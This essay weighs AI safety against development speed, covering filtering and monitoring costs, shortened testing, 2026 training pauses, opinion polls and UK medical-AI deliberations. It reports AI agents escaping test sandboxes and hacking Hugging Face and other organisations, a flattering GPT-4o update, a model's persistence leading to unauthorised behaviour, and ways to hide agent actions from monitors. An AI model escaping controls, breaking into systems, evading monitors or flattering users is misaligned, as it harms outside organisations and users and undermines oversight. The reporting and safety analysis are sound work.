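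Filtering should take an even smaller share of the computation for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while training also depends on the size of the model. With the same text and filter, the share would fall to about 0.08 percent for a model ten times as large. The models in this experiment had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than the leading commercial ones are thought to have. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining text.

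The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also makes a model less useful to people who need the missing knowledge, such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps control of its model could give trusted users a separate database.

Dangerous biology is a good subject for filtering because most customers never ask about it. Developers can't filter out an ability that makes a model both useful and dangerous. For example, customers want an AI agent that keeps trying when a task is difficult, but such an agent may also keep trying when it reaches a barrier it isn't supposed to cross.

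For dangers like that, a developer can monitor the model while it works, which takes much more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

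If chips were the only constraint, monitoring would turn ten weeks of such work into twelve. The 20 percent figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company says the overhead varies a lot between workloads. It is still large compared with the filter's, and it continues for as long as the model is in use.

### Testing in days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

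OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It was claiming to have saved time without reducing safety, while the newspaper's sources thought it had accepted less safety in exchange for speed. Both could be partly right. A program can repeat in hours a known test that used to take a person weeks, but it is less likely than a person to find an ability that nobody thought to test for, which the GPT-4 testers apparently did. METR, an independent organisation that examined o3 before its release, said it had relatively little time to do so.

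The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model rather than the one it released. OpenAI said the two were basically identical. If so, little was lost, but Boeing relied on a similar assumption about the 737 MAX. An outsider can't settle the dispute from the length of the tests alone, and would have to know how many serious faults the shorter ones missed.

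Later the same month, OpenAI released an update with a fault that longer tests of the same kind would probably also have missed. On 25 April it finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which OpenAI said could encourage anger or impulsive behaviour.

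OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and that a sample of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its tests before release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse because people often like to hear that they are right.

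A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update. The missing test for flattery would have taken little time, so it hardly pitted safety against speed. The testers' doubts did, because taking them seriously would have meant delaying a popular update to investigate a vague complaint. OpenAI later promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch, even if its numerical tests looked good.

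The withdrawal took only a few days because OpenAI could restore the previous version. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a short-lived mistake affected many of them.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Developers also write down in advance what they will do about dangerous models. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its version, the Preparedness Framework, under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

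Whether such an adjustment is harmless depends on the type of danger. If a rival's model already helps anyone make a weapon, a second model with the same weakness may add little risk, because people who want that help can already get it. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, each system adds to the total risk, so a company can't justify being careless by pointing to a careless rival.

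Anthropic changed its rules in a similar direction. In February 2026, according to Semafor, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, and a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves much like this, taking precautions only as far as its lead allows.

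These changes show that both companies expected keeping strict promises to put them at a disadvantage against competitors. They don't prove that either company became less careful, and both later acted more cautiously than the new rules might suggest. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 even though, according to Amodei, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that delays voluntarily can also choose not to delay, and outsiders can't then accuse it of breaking a promise.

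OpenAI has since begun to change its framework again, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make an equally rigorous case for AI.

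### The pauses and restrictions of late 2026

OpenAI made these changes after its models caused harm during testing. The agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. The article also lists incidents at Meta and Google.

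The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or restricted from July 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of text.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied; many runs were still waiting on 18 August | Each run once it met new security rules |
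| OpenAI, August | The same incident, and evidence that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The training, with more monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run |
| Anthropic, August | Its models' break-ins during tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Work under stricter rules |
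| OpenAI, 3 September | GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | General access to those abilities | No end date | Release to selected organisations, then wider release of a restricted version |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's safety standard | Its planned October release | No release date given | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
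| Anthropic, November | A higher safety standard, not an incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January |
| Anthropic, November | Concern that safety was falling behind | General release of new advanced models | Still in force on 30 November | Nothing by that date |
| Anthropic, November | Risk that AI speeds up its own development | Immediate use of new models in AI research | 14 days for each model | Use after the wait |

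The August pause was only partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research and work on customer products also continued. Even so, OpenAI says that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI gave the date its largest run restarted in a later post, *Path to Astra*.

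OpenAI's safety measures for GPT-6 Astra limited what the public can do with the model but did not delay its release much. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework, and it began releasing the model less than four weeks later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Most customers lose nothing, but people who defend computer systems lose a useful tool unless OpenAI admits them to the group.

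GPT-6.1 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI couldn't simply remove what made it dangerous. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Since customers want persistence in an agent, OpenAI's unwillingness to release the model is good evidence that safety sometimes requires a developer to give up something it values.

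OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Beaumont's earlier report links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI later gave the research model's internet access as the reason.

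During those 11 days, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, including ways for agents to leave their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

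This suggests that a short pause can make training safer, which is only an assumption in many of the models of delay. But OpenAI could presumably have attacked its own defences months earlier, without stopping any training, so postponing that work may have caused much of the September delay.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, reviewed OpenAI's systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several further weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

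Anthropic's delay is different because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he says the company wanted better security for its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and better alignment, meaning behaviour that follows human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough.

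The company also diverted some of its research staff to safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical employees and was now moving more than 100 others, some of them senior. The company also says it fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though that count doesn't measure how serious they were.

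Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the pause on general release and the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in AI research. It also reports that the company kept updating its best models in the preceding months, so the pause seems to apply only to new and more advanced ones. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project proposes. The shorter wait gives Anthropic time to test a model before relying on it, but slows AI-assisted research very little.

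### What the delays cost the companies

A six-week delay is almost half of a three-month lead over another US company, but between an eighth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks US models may lead Chinese ones. A delay also means losing more progress when progress is faster. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a delay stopped all progress, a company would now lose as much improvement in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier. Delaying pretraining doesn't stop all progress, because the company can keep improving its existing models.

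OpenAI's customers probably waited weeks longer for a better Astra. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, customers missed an intermediate version, but GPT-6.2 wasn't late.

Neither company's business seems to have suffered much so far. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, up from a reported $40 billion or more in mid-August. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record.

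But these figures can't show that safety cost the companies little money. A pause in training affects the products a company will sell months later, while its current revenue comes from models it has already finished. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra between its August and September pauses. Both companies might have earned more without the delays.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what a delay might cost. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $65 billion and a new model would add 10 percent. Releasing the model six weeks late would lose the company about $750 million, or a little over 1 percent of annual revenue. If the delay instead led customers worth 2 percent of revenue to switch permanently to a rival, the company would lose $1.3 billion every year. The long-term cost depends mainly on whether customers come back, which nobody outside the companies can observe.

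Investors' reactions are also inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Some investors may have thought the delay made an expensive disaster less likely, but the rise could have had many other causes, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already swung widely. The company's value had reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion.

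Caution may also help a developer recruit, which would make up for some of what it loses by being careful. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals take more interest in a practice after a few candidates turn them down for lacking it. thezvi thinks this effect is real but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they believe it will help them fit in. He partly accepts Anthropic's claim to have sacrificed revenue for safety. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

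That last possibility makes the pauses hard to interpret. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers might have to stop for legal or commercial reasons, even if its managers care little about safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of willingness to give up time for safety, because it didn't follow an incident at the time. But Amodei was also calling for rules that would slow his competitors, and a delay makes that request more convincing.

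There is also no comparison group. To measure how much the pauses delayed releases, one would need to know when OpenAI and Anthropic would have released the same models without them. A developer that didn't pause wouldn't be an adequate comparison, because developers also differ in talent, chips and plans. Most information about the length and effects of the pauses comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to present every delay as both a sacrifice and a responsible choice.

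The delays may also become longer. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Employees of both companies said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that the public might never get them. Neither company has announced a general halt. If they keep their best models for internal use, their customers will bear much of the burden of caution, and some of the danger will remain inside the companies.

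The benefits of a pause are even harder to see than its costs, because nobody can identify the businesses that an AI agent would have attacked if OpenAI had kept training in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which gives some idea of the harm that further training could have caused.

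## Opinion polls that ask people to choose between safety and speed

The public seems to have sided with the companies that delayed AI models in late 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a poll by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

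Both polls followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, but earlier polls also found large majorities for caution. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in June that 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 80 percent of voters would put protecting the public before promoting innovation. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the US campaign group Demand Progress, had similar results.

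People outside the United States also favor caution in polls, though not always by such wide margins. A survey by the Health Foundation, a UK charity, found that people preferred safeguards to speed and economic benefit by about 70 to 30 percent (*Attitudes to technology and AI in health care*, 2026). Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the results of a poll that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico, which asked people in six Western countries whether to pause work on more powerful AI. Magyar Nemzet reports, apparently from the same poll, that 53 percent of Britons and Canadians would accept their country falling behind in return for safety.

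Quinnipiac also found that 81 percent put safety ahead of innovation, but news reports differ on how the question described the alternative to safety. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes it as staying ahead in the innovation race, while Choi (최), writing for the South Korean news site Newspim, describes it as pursuing innovation. Someone could rank safety above winning a race but not above innovation itself. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey published without a named sponsor, put the choice more simply.

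The table gives the pollsters' own words in quotation marks and paraphrases the rest.

| Source | Sponsor | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 US adults | Require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development"? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| El Balad | Quinnipiac University | Same poll | Should safety come before innovation? | Yes 81% |
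| El Balad | Quinnipiac University | Same poll | What should companies do about powerful AI? | Stop until they can evaluate its safety 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |
| Labow | AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8% |
| *Trump and AI* | None named | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 US likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety 76%, innovation 12%, not sure 11% |
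| Irtafax | Politico | 13–15 September 2026, over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for the benefits? | Pause 45–51%, continue 31–40% |
| Magyar Nemzet | Apparently Politico | Apparently the same poll, Britain and Canada | Would you accept your country falling behind if that made AI safe? | Yes 53% |
| Verasight | Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
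| Fox News | Fox News | 15–18 May 2026, 1,002 US registered voters | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | Public 80%, innovation 19% |
| Demand Progress | Demand Progress | October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Must companies "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public"? | Yes 76%, no 12%, unsure 12% |
| Health Foundation | Health Foundation | 30 July–1 October 2025, 8,000 people in the UK | "a lot of evidence to prove AI tools work" or "AI tools are available quickly"? | Evidence 72%, speed 28% |
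| Health Foundation | Health Foundation | Same survey | "strict rules and regulations" or "we encourage companies to develop AI in the UK"? | Rules 71%, development 29% |
| Health Foundation | Health Foundation | Same survey | "a human checks an AI tool's outputs" or test results "as quickly as possible"? | Human check 70%, speed 30% |

### What a forced choice can show

A forced choice shows which of two goods people rank higher, but not how much of one they would give up for more of the other. In the earlier example of a developer looking for faults, someone who weighs safety against delay would stop testing after six weeks, and someone with a threshold would stop after seven. Someone who puts any gain in safety ahead of any gain in speed might never stop. All three could tell a pollster that safety matters more than speed, so Quinnipiac's 81 percent may include people who would accept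 very different delays.

Quinnipiac's question about pace is more informative because it offered four answers. Only 30 percent chose to stop, and that option meant stopping only until companies can evaluate the system's safety. The people who told Demand Progress that companies should prove their systems safe also seem to want a threshold rather than an endless search for faults. But neither question specifies how safe a system must be, which determines how long a delay would last.

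A forced choice also implies that people can't have both speed and safety. Someone who believes hospitals adopt trustworthy tools faster might choose strict rules without expecting to lose any speed. The Health Foundation itself says its trade-offs "are not clear cut" and that good regulation might balance speed and safety.

Most Americans may not consider slower AI development a drawback. If 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes something many of them want anyway. To measure what people would sacrifice for safety, a pollster has to ask whether they would give up a benefit they value.

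In a Health Foundation poll, 70 percent of people preferred a human check to faster test results. But only 55 percent thought it was more important for health advice to always come from a person than for people to get it as quickly as possible. Many people apparently want a human to check the AI's work but don't need a human to do all of it.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 11 countries in which people's caution also depended on AI's benefits. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when AI destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. This suggests that people weigh harms against benefits when the harm is unemployment, though they might not do the same for a risk of extinction.

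Forced choices can also make opinions look firmer than they are. The Health Foundation's pairs had no middle option. Elsewhere in the survey, 32 percent agreed that AI is safe to use for patient care, 23 percent disagreed, and the other 45 percent took neither side. In *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, Dessewffy (2026) reports that 41 to 45 percent of people in five European countries were neutral or undecided about AI's merits. These people might well change their answers after a discussion.

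### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, asking in eight ways about federal oversight of AI.

| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
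| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The 19-point range probably overstates the effect of wording, because the questions also describe different policies. The two questions about formal review are the most alike. Comparing the review to drug approval and offering a light touch as the alternative raised support by only three points, which is within the poll's margin of error.

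The alternative offered can matter much more. When the institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21 percent did. These answers are consistent if most voters prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. But a campaigner could truthfully report either figure as the share of voters who chose a ban.

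Leaving out undecided people also raises the figures. Verasight reports no undecided answers on independent review, whereas about 16 percent of the institute's respondents neither supported nor opposed mandatory testing. Among the rest, 85 percent supported testing, close to Verasight's 89 percent.

The institute takes a side on AI policy. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path", and AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) accompanies its results with a call for legislation. The wording of its questions may have favored that side. The mandatory standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. The institute also recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join.

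Its political aims don't explain the general result, since Fox News, which employs one Democratic and one Republican polling firm, found a similar majority. But the Fox question isn't neutral either, because few people want to say that protecting the public should come second.

Some questions measure distrust of companies more than willingness to wait. In Stone (2026), *The UK AI Compass*, 85 percent of Britons preferred strong safety laws, and 10 percent preferred trusting companies to innovate responsibly. Someone who distrusts AI companies could choose the laws without having any view about delay, and 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they distrust these companies. When Stone asked whether to share patient data with technology companies to improve health services, the two sides were only seven points apart.

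### Falling behind other countries

Many people want both safety and national success. If 81 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety first and 69 percent called competing with China important, at least half must have given both answers.

Other polls show less concern about competition, but their figures for concern count only people who called it extremely or very important. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), slightly under half of Americans told AP-NORC that competing with China was this important, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, and 22 percent considered it unimportant. Quinnipiac's 69 percent probably includes people who answered "somewhat important",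 which would explain most of the difference.

Support for caution tends to be weaker when a question says that the respondent's country might fall behind. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports that 63 percent of Americans in the Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable. Trump voters favoured a pause by 44 to 40 percent, yet almost half said the US shouldn't fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Among Britons and Canadians, 53 percent would accept falling behind, a much smaller majority than the 80 percent or more in some American polls, even though neither country leads the race.

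However, Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that most of 2,702 US voters preferred stricter regulation even when told that the US might lose its lead as a result. Voters may be more willing to risk the lead for stricter regulation than for a slowdown, or the two polls may have described the loss differently.

Mentioning China may not be enough to change people's answers. Balara (2025) reports that when Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development of AI and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. The question didn't include a warning that careful development would make the US lose its lead. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, after considering the threat of China leading the world in AI, 33 percent of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as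 possible. The group calls this a 14 percent increase from respondents' first answers, presumably meaning 14 percentage points.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, but most also thought the US must develop it faster than China. Both would be possible if China slowed down too. A question about falling behind assumes that other countries will keep developing AI, so it can't show how many people would support the kind of verified agreement in Gan's model.

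### Whether using AI shows consent

People's behaviour seems to contradict their caution. TechSpot reports that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33 percent in April 2025 to 27 percent in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. Economists often trust what people do more than what they say, and people give up nothing by telling a pollster that safety comes first.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Magyar Nemzet, thinks people have come to fear AI before gaining much experience with it, because a third of respondents had never or hardly ever used it. Stone's survey gives this some support, since 31 percent of AI users were excited about the technology, compared with 11 percent of non-users. But people who already like AI are more likely to try it. In Quinnipiac's polls, Americans' views became more negative as more of them used AI, and Rutgers' *Americans Use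 Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that worry wasn't limited to people who avoid it.

Using a product shows that people find it worthwhile, but not that they accept the risks its developer imposes on society. Suppose 100 million people each get a benefit worth 100 a year from AI, but the industry they pay for creates a danger that does each of them 1,000 worth of harm. If everyone stopped using AI, each would be better off by 900. If only one person stopped, she would lose the benefit of 100, and if the danger is proportional to the number of users, the harm to her would fall by only 0.00001. So she can reasonably keep using AI while voting for a rule that slows everyone down, just as a driver can support stricter exhaust limits and still drive to work.

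People also can't escape the danger by refusing to use AI, and some have to use it because their employer expects it. Using today's chatbot doesn't mean someone agrees to the release of a much more powerful system next year.

Heavy use shows that people would lose something if a government took existing AI products away. That fits the CBS finding that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. But a pause on more powerful models would let people keep the tools they already have. Someone who uses AI every day could therefore choose Public First's pause option, which described AI as already good enough, without contradicting their own behaviour.

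## Public deliberations on medical AI in the United Kingdom

Forced-choice polls can't show whether people want AI to meet a minimum level of safety or want safety always to come before speed. In a public deliberation, a small, broadly representative group receives information, questions experts and discusses the subject before giving its view. Its members can therefore explain how much safety they want and for which uses. In spring 2026, researchers held two sets of discussions about medical AI for the national commission advising the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA.

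### The workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff

The research company Ipsos ran the larger set in March and April for the Health Foundation, whose poll had found that people preferred safeguards to speed by about 70 to 30 percent. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* gives the number of participants as 78, who broadly reflected the UK population. An earlier summary from the regulator gives 75, a difference too small to matter. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as UK-wide, although all three locations were in England or Wales.

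The process consisted of three workshops, held partly online and partly in person. Experts briefed the participants, who then examined real uses of AI and different ways of regulating them. The organisers asked participants what regulation should mainly aim to achieve and how they would trade off accuracy, speed and equity. They also asked what makes a regulatory approach trustworthy and which safeguards would give people confidence in medical AI.

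Members of the commission helped design the research and could watch the in-person sessions. Their involvement probably made them more likely to use the results, but it also gave them some influence over the questions. The questions were about how to regulate medical AI and were largely based on the assumption that hospitals would use it.

Participants saw benefits in AI, especially in reducing administrative work. Their highest priority for regulation was accuracy. Ipsos reports that most expected an AI tool to match or outperform the clinician who would otherwise do the work, "given enough time in a real-world setting". It is unclear whether the tool or the clinician is given the time, and the two readings imply quite different standards.

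If the phrase means that the clinician has enough time, the standard is stricter than much of today's care. Suppose a doctor with plenty of time finds 92 of 100 tumours, a rushed doctor finds 85, and an AI tool finds 88. The tool would fail the standard despite finding more tumours than the rushed doctor. Kalra and Groves's argument for introducing driverless cars early would support using it. If the phrase instead means that a tool may take some time to reach the clinician's level, participants were willing to let developers improve it while it is in use.

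Participants also valued speed, because it could shorten waits for care, but Ipsos describes it as "a secondary benefit unlocked only after accuracy and oversight are assured". Participants were mostly more concerned about wrong answers than late ones. This is a stronger preference for safety than it may seem, because waiting can also harm patients, for example when a cancer grows before the result arrives.

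Participants wanted human oversight particularly for riskier uses, such as diagnosis, and generally thought that AI should support clinicians instead of replacing them. They accepted lighter requirements for lower-risk uses, such as administrative tasks, as long as every use still had robust oversight. They also wanted continuous monitoring after release, clear accountability, and regulators who could step in if something went wrong.

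The Health Foundation turned these views into five principles. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) names four of them:

- Accuracy is the public's top priority.
- Human oversight is a critical condition for using AI.
- Regulation should be proportionate to the risks.
- AI should not result in worse care for any group.

The remaining principle probably concerns monitoring and accountability, which are the only other demands in Ipsos' summary.

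A tool can improve care on average and still violate the principle about worse care. Suppose a tool finds five more cancers per thousand patients in a group that makes up 90 percent of the population, but two fewer per thousand in everyone else. On average, it finds 4.3 more per thousand. A regulator who weighed only total benefits would approve the tool, but one who followed the principle would require the developer to fix it or keep it from being used on the smaller group.

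### Young people, carers and people with learning disabilities

A group that reflects the whole population will contain few people with any particular disability or caring duty. The MHRA therefore asked National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities, to consult people whom public deliberations may miss. National Voices held three two-hour online workshops in March 2026, with 26 people in total. Its report, *Good regulation for AI in healthcare*, found that participants broadly supported medical AI if it came with safeguards and human oversight.

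The participants discussed three kinds of tool: a "scribe" that listens to a consultation and writes notes, a system that assesses how urgently patients need care and books appointments, and a tool for diagnosis. The organisers presented several trade-offs, including "safety vs innovation" and "speed vs scrutiny".

Participants in all three groups supported innovation in principle but consistently put safety first. Whether they found a tool acceptable depended on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could detect and correct it, and who it would harm. These criteria are sensible, and under them a tool isn't low-risk just because it's labelled "administrative". A doctor can correct an AI scribe's notes at the end of a consultation, but if a booking system wrongly sends a very ill patient to the back of the queue, nobody may notice until she gets worse.

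Participants acknowledged that AI could save time, but they still wanted rigorous testing before use, active monitoring afterwards and a way to stop a system that caused harm. They wanted more scrutiny for riskier tools. The groups emphasised different things, as the table shows.

| Group | Safety and innovation | Speed and scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 11 young people aged 16 to 25 | Worried that a service under pressure would take shortcuts | Wanted rules in place before widespread use, and learning from errors without wider access to identifiable data |
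| 6 people with a learning disability | Set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions and would tolerate far fewer errors | Wanted clear proof of safety, and warned that a serious mistake could easily destroy trust |
| 9 unpaid carers | Thought human judgement essential because AI misses emotional context | Wanted benchmarks, professional oversight and a way to stop a system, but differed on how to balance speed against reassurance |

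The young people's caution may surprise some readers. Emma Rigby, who runs a young people's health charity that worked on the project, told National Voices that people often assume "digital natives" are enthusiastic about everything digital.

The people with learning disabilities came closest to treating safety as non-negotiable. However, their red lines restrict what AI may decide and don't require developers to make every tool as safe as possible before anyone uses it. The group had only six people, too few to show whether people with learning disabilities generally hold stricter views. But they have good reason to, because a person who finds it hard to describe symptoms or question a decision is more exposed to a tool's mistakes.

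A single national standard might satisfy most patients and still allow a tool that is too unreliable for people who are less able to spot its errors. Applying the strictest group's standard to everyone would make other patients wait longer. A regulator could instead approve the tool for some patients first, but that could produce the two-tier service that carers warned about. Participants regarded exclusion from care as a safety risk in itself, so they wouldn't necessarily accept a fast rollout that helped only people who are comfortable with digital services.

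### Staged authorisation

On 10 September 2026, the commission published 44 recommendations. The MHRA says it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year. Only about a hundred took part in the two sets of discussions described above. Others answered surveys, attended meetings or responded to an open call for evidence.

Responses to the open call depended heavily on people's interests. Among the patients and members of the public who responded, 77 percent thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65 percent of industry respondents thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. These figures cover only people who felt strongly enough to reply, so they can't show how widely others share these views.

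The commission's most important proposal for the speed of deployment is staged authorisation, which it compares to the "L-plates" that learner drivers in Britain display on their cars. Learners may use real roads before passing their test, but only with an experienced driver beside them. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* gives further details. The scheme would work roughly like this:

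1. A developer has a promising new model but not yet the real-world evidence for full authorisation. The MHRA lets it put the model into limited use.
2. The developer works with healthcare providers that can show they are ready, for instance because they have staff and procedures for managing the risks.
3. Healthcare professionals use the model under close supervision and with extra risk controls.
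4. The developer collects evidence on how safe and accurate the model is in practice.
5. If the evidence is good enough, the MHRA grants fuller authorisation and more providers can use the model.
6. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use.

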